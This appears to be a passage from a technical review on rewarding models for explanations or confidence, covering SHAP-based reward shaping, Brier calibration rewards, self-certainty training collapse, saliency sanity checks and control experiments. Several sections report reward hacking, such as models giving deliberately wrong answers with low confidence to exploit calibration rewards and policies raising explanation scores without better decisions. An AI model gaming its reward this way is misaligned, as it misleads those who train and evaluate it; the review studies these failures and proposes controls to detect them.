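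Most of the human-decision reward's advantage comes from posts written by AI. With this reward, 81.4% of the explanations for AI posts pointed to signs of AI writing, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Explanations from the other methods mainly pointed to signs of human writing, regardless of who wrote the post.

The experiment had no group that saw only the model's verdict. A language model that read the original, untrained explanations in place of a human identified the author 76.4% of the time, so showing people its answer might have helped them more than any hint. The reward also doesn't measure why the model reaches its verdict, so the hints it produces can be useful but aren't evidence about the model's own decision process.

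### Spreading one reward over many tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives the whole response one score, so the policy gets no direct signal about which of several hundred tokens earned it. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP or LIME to the reward model and uses the resulting attributions, which explain the reward model rather than the policy, to divide the score among the tokens.

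A softmax turns the attributions into shares eₜ that sum to one. Token t receives w₁·eₜ·r, where r is the score, and the remaining w₂·r is not divided among the tokens. The weights w₁ and w₂ sum to one. If the score is 2, the weights are equal, and the shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then the three tokens receive 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the undivided part is 1, which keeps the total at 2.

Koo and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With no discounting, the total reward for each response does stay the same. But the attributions depend on the complete response, so a later token can change the shares of earlier ones. Suppose two alternative final words both lead to a score of 1, but one is assigned a share of 0.5 and the other 0.8. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on, so if the whole score were divided among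 the tokens, it would favour the second word even though both responses score the same.

Another problem is that when the score is negative, the softmax gives the largest penalty to the token that raised the score most, because that token has the largest share.

The results are mixed. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the average score was 5.94 with the ordinary reward, 5.91 with SHAP and 5.86 with LIME, although a judge model chose the SHAP and LIME versions slightly more often. A search over weights that combined SHAP and LIME raised the score to 6.58, while adding attention as a third signal lowered it to 5.74. The search trains the policy and continues from the best version, so the searched policies also had more training. The main comparison has no run with uniform or shuffled shares, so it can't show whether the attributions matter or whether any early feedback would have the same effect.

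### Paying for confidence or for calibration

Language models can also state their confidence in an answer as a number between 0 and 1. If training adds a bonus equal to that number, the bonus is largest at 1 however likely the answer is to be correct, so the model learns to state full confidence every time.

The Brier score, (c − y)², penalises the gap between confidence and outcome. Its average is

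p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest at c = p. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.24 for stating 60%.

Used alone, this penalty has an unwelcome optimum. A model that gives an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence pays nothing, which is better than paying 0.24 for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being correct:

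R = y − (c − y)²

At c = p, the average is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The weight k on the Brier penalty also matters, because the average reward is p − k·p(1 − p). At k = 2 and p = 0.3 this is −0.12, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, is again better. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the reward preserves the incentive to answer well only for k up to 1. A logarithmic penalty of weight 1 also fails, since an attempt with p = 0.6 averages −0.07. Tan, Lin and colleagues also found models exploiting such rewards on ordinary question datasets by giving wrong answers with low confidence to some questions.

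Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
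| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that is right 63% of the time and always outputs 100% confidence would get the same figures. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

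A model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing likely from unlikely answers, though. It could state 62% confidence for every question and have a calibration error of zero, with a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so it does distinguish between them, but only moderately well.

The classifier is a strong alternative that leaves the policy unchanged, but it requires a second large model. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the classifier matched the Brier-trained model's calibration error of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better. Instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34 on the original task.

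*RL-ARC* (October 2026) still uses the same reward, combining it with stated confidence in both the reasoning and the answer. Li and colleagues subtract confidence from the reward when training their segmentation model. The advantage is r − c, where r is the reward and c is the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. At c = 0.9, a perfect response (r = 1) gets an advantage of only 0.1 and a worthless one (r = 0) gets −0.9, so the largest corrections go to confident mistakes.

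### Long training on certainty

Several groups have rewarded models for certainty without checking their answers, hoping to train on questions with no answer key. Most of their measures use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens rather than the confidence it states. One is self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's distribution over the next token. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. Self-certainty has no upper limit, like the entropy-based SHAP bonus in network slicing.

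He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. For example, one reward is given for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, this reward pushes its accuracy on that question towards 100%. If the percentages are reversed, the reward pushes it towards zero. Training therefore helps at first if the model's preferred answers are mostly right.

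Accuracy rose and then fell with every method He and colleagues tested, and the timing depended more on the original model than on the settings. Other experiments found the same decline:

- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used majority agreement as the reward. Agreement suddenly jumped to its maximum while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed.
- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared several certainty rewards on programming problems. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, because shorter responses scored as more certain however hard the problem was. With ordinary GRPO, they stayed at about 5,300.
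- *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs with two small models in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell to zero.

The last result qualifies a more hopeful one from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced self-certainty as the only reward. Using negative self-certainty directly as the loss led to collapse, but training was stable when self-certainty only weighted the updates, as in GRPO. The later runs collapsed with the same reward on other models, so comparing answers within a group evidently doesn't prevent collapse in general.

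In Damani and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the correctness and calibration rewards both rose smoothly throughout training. Their reward includes y, so it needs an answer key, which certainty rewards were meant to avoid. He and colleagues found that certainty rewards can still be useful where no key exists, on small sets of questions from one domain. On such sets, training didn't collapse even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong.

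## Can a policy raise its explanation score without deciding any better?

An explanation score is evidence about a policy only if good policies tend to score higher than bad ones, and training on the score can remove that difference. The collapse of some language models trained on self-certainty alone is an extreme case of this common problem.

Suppose half the policies a team trains rely on the true cause of reward and half on a shortcut. After training, the team computes an explanation score, which is high for 80% of the policies that use the cause and 20% of those that use the shortcut. A high score then raises the probability that a policy uses the cause from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the team adds the score to the training objective, and 95% of the policies in each group reach a high score. If the groups are still equal in size, a policy with a high score has only a 50% chance of using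 the cause. Training on the score may also have increased the share of policies that use the cause, say to 70%. But the team can't tell from the score whether the share is 50% or 70%, because high scores are equally common in both groups, so it needs a different measurement.

Training against an interpretability signal can make the signal less informative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of explainers. Some attribution methods guarantee that their scores add up to the change in the model's output, so they pass a test of that property even if the scores are otherwise poor. DeepXplain's higher confidence score is similarly weak evidence because the score was also a training reward.

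A policy can raise its explanation score without deciding any better if the explainer doesn't reflect the policy, the target is wrong, the policy supplies its own target, or the loss works only as generic regularisation.

### Explainers that don't reflect the policy

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two minimal tests for explainers of image classifiers. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The other compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

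Plain input gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps with random weights as with learned ones, and these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the signed maps and the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute-value maps stayed similar because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which hadn't changed. An alignment loss that uses absolute values of such an attribution therefore compares the target partly with the image itself, which training can't alter.

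These tests can rule out an explainer, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favor. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, gave different explanations when the weights were randomized. The outcome also depends on the task. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

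Explaining an agent is harder because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Suppose an agent's Q-values are 10 for moving left and 9.5 for moving right, and hiding the number of remaining lives lowers them to 6 and 5.5. Both values fall by 4, but the agent still chooses left. The consistency loss of Bertoin and colleagues compares Q-values, so it would penalise a mask that hid the lives display even though the display doesn't affect the choice.

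Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, therefore measured the two parts separately. They tested five explainers that alter the screen, using 1,000 states from each of four games. An explainer's performance depended considerably on whether they measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the action. When they randomised the agents' weights, LIME's maps kept much of their edge pattern, probably because LIME divides the screen into segments without using the network. Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for game-playing agents, responded only weakly to changes in the output layer, which turns the network's features into action values.

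### Testing claims about Atari agents

People can draw the wrong conclusions even from an accurate saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour as well as describing where it was looking. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

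Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims using rewritten Atari games, which let them change the game instead of the pixels. One was the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, but when the experimenters moved the wall sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels. The maps may have been accurate, in which case the mistake was in how people interpreted them.

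In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The experimenters fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Play got worse, so the display did affect the agent's decisions. But the highlight stayed nearly the same whether the change hurt play a little or a lot, and the correlations between the change in salience and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. A third claim, that the agent pays more attention to enemies as they come closer, also failed. When the experimenters varied the enemies' distance, its correlation with salience was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

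Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. They studied only two games and one learning algorithm, so the result doesn't show that explanations based on saliency maps are usually false. It still shows a risk for alignment losses, because a loss that rewards salience on the tunnel in Breakout could reach its minimum with an agent that responds to certain bricks in certain places and has no general ability to aim.

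### Newer evidence on agents' attention

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more favourable picture. They add up the saliency on each object in a game, track the totals throughout training and test them against behaviour. In Breakout, two Q-learning methods ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while PPO and the related method A2C ended with about 20%. Changing the colour of the bricks made the Q-learning agents fail almost completely but left the PPO and A2C agents' scores about the same. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall, which no agent attended to much, had no measurable effect on any agent.

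Agents were also trained on a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. They kept paying some attention to this ball, and in controlled trials they sometimes went after it. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences. The main attention patterns also appeared with three other saliency methods.

Saliency totals for whole objects can therefore predict how an agent will behave, at least in simple games. But Beylier and colleagues measured attention without training on it. Their results support using saliency as a check, but don't show whether it would remain as informative if it were part of the training objective.

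Other recent work finds that explanations match behaviour less closely. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, applied three attribution methods to networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. For the same type of network, input gradients put about 60% of the importance on vehicle capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery time windows. If a designer wanted the policy to rely mainly on capacity, the alignment loss could be low with input gradients and high with integrated gradients.

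*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions with interventions on 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its measured effect was 0.26. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The features did not come from an agent, but the result is a reason for caution in any system that uses signed SHAP values as a target.

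### Wrong targets and circular targets

Even with a perfect explainer, a policy can get a high explanation score by matching the wrong target. In the two-feature example, a reversed target brought the alignment loss to zero and made the policy depend more on the shortcut. The true cause of a failure may also have no location, in which case no map can mark it.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether classifiers whose attributions match an expert's mask also generalise better. They began with artificial images in which the task was to count crosses. A small box indicated the correct answer in the training images but the wrong one in the test images. On this task, attribution and accuracy improved together.

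They then used chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. A similar experiment on pneumonia reversed the link between the disease and the angle of the X-ray between training and testing. The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Overlap compares the pixels that integrated gradients rates most important with the expert's mask.

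| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Same internal activity with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Gradient penalty on the difference between classes | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

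For enlarged hearts, the method with the most overlap was not the most accurate. For pneumonia, the method that raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 had the lowest overlap in the table, so anyone judging these classifiers by their saliency maps would have rejected the best one.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that misleading clues may also exist inside the masks. If two hospitals' machines produce images with different contrast, for example, the difference is visible in the lungs as well as at the edges. The masks were also crude in the heart experiment, where a single circle hid the edges of every image. The weak link between overlap and accuracy may therefore be due as much to the masks as to attribution. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and that the changes between training and testing were large.

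A target that comes from the policy itself has a different weakness. Depending on the starting weights, it can push the policy towards the true cause or towards the shortcut, and the loss falls either way, as in the two-feature example.

One way to detect this is to train several agents from different random starts and check whether their explanations highlight the same features, as Afifi does for the routing networks. If the target only strengthens each agent's initial preference, the explanations are likely to differ. Matching explanations are less informative, because a shortcut can be easier to learn from every starting point. On the artificial images with crosses, ordinary training repeatedly led to the same shortcut.

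### When irrelevant targets help just as much

An alignment loss can also improve decisions for reasons unrelated to its target. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found this in models that answer questions about images. These models often learn the most common answer to each type of question and ignore the image. One benchmark tests for this by having different common answers in training and testing. Two alignment methods had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 percentage points, which their designers attributed to better use of the image.

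Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with deliberately bad targets. The table shows accuracy for HINT, averaged over five runs. HINT penalises a model if it ranks image regions differently than people do.

| Target | Common answers differ in the test | Common answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Regions people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 60.3% |
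| Random regions | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| New random regions in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 59.4% |

The other method gave the same pattern on the changed test. Adding any of the four targets raised accuracy by about 8 points, to between 49.1% and 49.2%, so the choice of target made almost no difference. The models with relevant and irrelevant targets also tended to get the same questions right and wrong.

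Shrestha and colleagues argue that the added loss interferes with training and makes the model forget the common answers. This helps when those answers are wrong in the test and hurts when they are still right. To check, they replaced the alignment loss with a penalty that doesn't use the image regions and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9%.

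Models trained on relevant regions had better explanation scores than those trained on irrelevant or random regions, but their answers were no more accurate. Their correct answers depended on a relevant region more often, although the share was still only 30% for HINT.

### Replies from question answering

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) designed *VisFIS* to pass this test. It trains a model to answer from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only irrelevant regions, to give irrelevant regions little importance and to match human importance maps. The table shows results on artificial scenes where the relevant objects are known exactly. Agreement is the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human map, multiplied by 100.

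| Training | Accuracy when common answers change | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden, no annotations | 39.1% | 17.3 |
| Matching human maps only | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| All four VisFIS objectives | 43.8% | 22.7 |

With random annotations, the full method fell to 33.3%, so the human annotations clearly mattered. But random annotations are easy to beat, because they train the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. Hiding random regions is a better comparison, since it needs no annotations and doesn't harm the model. It produced about a third of the 7-point gain, which suggests that generic regularisation was part of the effect.

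The most accurate model agreed less with human maps than the ordinary one did, and across all models, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14. Ying and colleagues found a much stronger relationship among individual answers with high-fidelity explanations. About 90% of these answers were correct when the explanation agreed most with the human map, compared with about 12.5% when it agreed least. Among answers with low-fidelity explanations, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that matching a target helps only if the explainer reflects the model.

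Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame inaccurate targets. These models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses objects or misnames them. In one large dataset, only 30% of training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The usual way of choosing targets, by position alone, marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them had the right content. These errors make it less surprising that random targets did equally well.

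Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data, corrected the targets and tested on questions that the models had enough information to answer. Matching attention to the targets had lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with the original training data, but with the corrected data it raised accuracy by 3.6 points over a model trained on the same data without the loss. For VisFIS, the gain grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points. Earlier studies had dismissed attention matching as ineffective, so a null result for an alignment loss can also come from bad targets.

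### Have similar controls failed for policies?

So far, sham targets have not matched real ones in experiments on policies. Performance did not improve with Pani and colleagues' uniform and central maps, the indiscriminate blurring that Guan and colleagues tried on Atari agents, or Berger and colleagues' central rectangle.

However, the question-answering test penalised habits from training, so anything that weakened those habits improved the score. An uninformative loss has no such advantage with the Atari agents, which played the same games in training and evaluation. The risk that such a loss improves the score should be greatest for agents tested in changed conditions, such as SGQN, which has not yet been tested with random masks.

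### Checking with a different signal

Despite these failures, a trained signal can still be useful if researchers judge it by a measure outside the training objective. Ying and colleagues trained on agreement with human maps, and accuracy on changed questions rose by 4.8 points. That gain is evidence that the training helped, because accuracy on those questions wasn't in the objective. Policies can be tested the same way.

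The test should compare at least four versions of the agent: one without the explanation term, one with the real target, one with a uniform target and one with shuffled targets, where each state gets another state's target. Shuffling removes the information about the particular state but keeps the typical shape and position of the maps. For example, if most human gaze falls near the centre of the screen, shuffled gaze will too. For a confidence reward, the equivalent is to replay the bonuses from another run. The agent with the real target has to outperform the one without an explanation term as well as those with uniform or shuffled targets, since a fake target can make an agent worse. Another good comparison is a simple regulariser that needs no explanations, like the zero-score penalty in question answering.

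Each version needs the same amount of tuning. If researchers try ten coefficients for the real target and one for the sham, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 standard deviations better even if neither the target nor the coefficient has any effect. Viviano and colleagues ran the same automated search for every method before training the final models. Tuning should also use separate data from the final comparison.

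Researchers should judge the explanations with an explainer that wasn't used in training. If the loss used input gradients, they could cover parts of the screen and measure how the action probabilities change. Different explainers can still produce the same results, though. SHAP and integrated gradients did so for a linear model in the experiment on language-model features. Cheah and colleagues' checks on length and copying were a step toward independent evaluation.

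### Changing the features an explanation names

A more direct check is to intervene on the features. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a two-sided version of the fidelity test, in which removing the features that the explanation marks as critical should hurt performance and removing the others should make little difference.

In the two-feature example, the attribution for the policy with weights (3.2, 0.8) identifies x1 as the main feature. When both features are 1, this policy chooses A with probability 0.98. Flipping x1 lowers the probability to 0.08, while flipping x2 lowers it only to 0.92. For the policy with weights (1, 3), flipping x1 gives 0.88 and flipping x2 gives 0.12. Flipping each feature therefore shows which one a policy mainly uses, regardless of its explanation score.

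*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies this idea to robots. The researchers switched off selected internal features while the robot policy attempted whole tasks, and compared the drop in success with the drop from switching off random features. For one policy, the three highest-ranked features accounted for nearly all of the drop. Running whole tasks matters because a small change in one action can lead to a very different situation later.

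Removing features can create inputs unlike any the network was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts an intervention as a test of fidelity only if the model's training covered such altered states. A test for shortcuts can't fully meet this condition, because if x1 and x2 always agree in training, any input that separates them is new. A reasonable compromise is to change the simulated world instead of the pixels, as Atrey and colleagues did, so that the agent at least receives a coherent scene. They also recommend writing down in advance which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow, so that the result can contradict the claim.

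The next step is to measure performance in changed conditions, because explanation scores are a poor substitute for this. Ying and colleagues tried to predict how accurately about 100 models would answer changed questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on changed ones. Adding three measures of whether the models used the right regions did not improve the prediction, with a correlation of 0.85.

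Performance in the original conditions still belongs in the results. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that truly uses the image wouldn't lose much training accuracy. A large drop is therefore a useful warning sign, but some loss is legitimate when a model gives up a shortcut.

### How many runs are enough?

Mendi and Bent (2026) show in *Why2Speak* that an apparent gain from rewarding faithful reasoning can be due to chance. They trained a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation, using a reward for correct decisions either alone or with a bonus for faithful reasoning. On a score that weights speaking and silence equally, the original model got 0.536, one run with the ordinary reward got 0.520, and one run with the bonus got 0.549. Mendi and Bent conclude that the three models are indistinguishable, because results varied by more than these differences when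 they repeated training from different random starts.

Detecting a difference d between two versions takes roughly 16·(s/d)² runs of each, where s is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If DeepXplain's F1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the formula gives about two runs per version for the combined gain of 0.028, though researchers would need a few more to estimate the standard deviation. For the 0.005 gain from adding the confidence reward to the alignment loss, it gives 64 runs per version. Publishing the result of every run, and not only the average, would let readers make this calculation.
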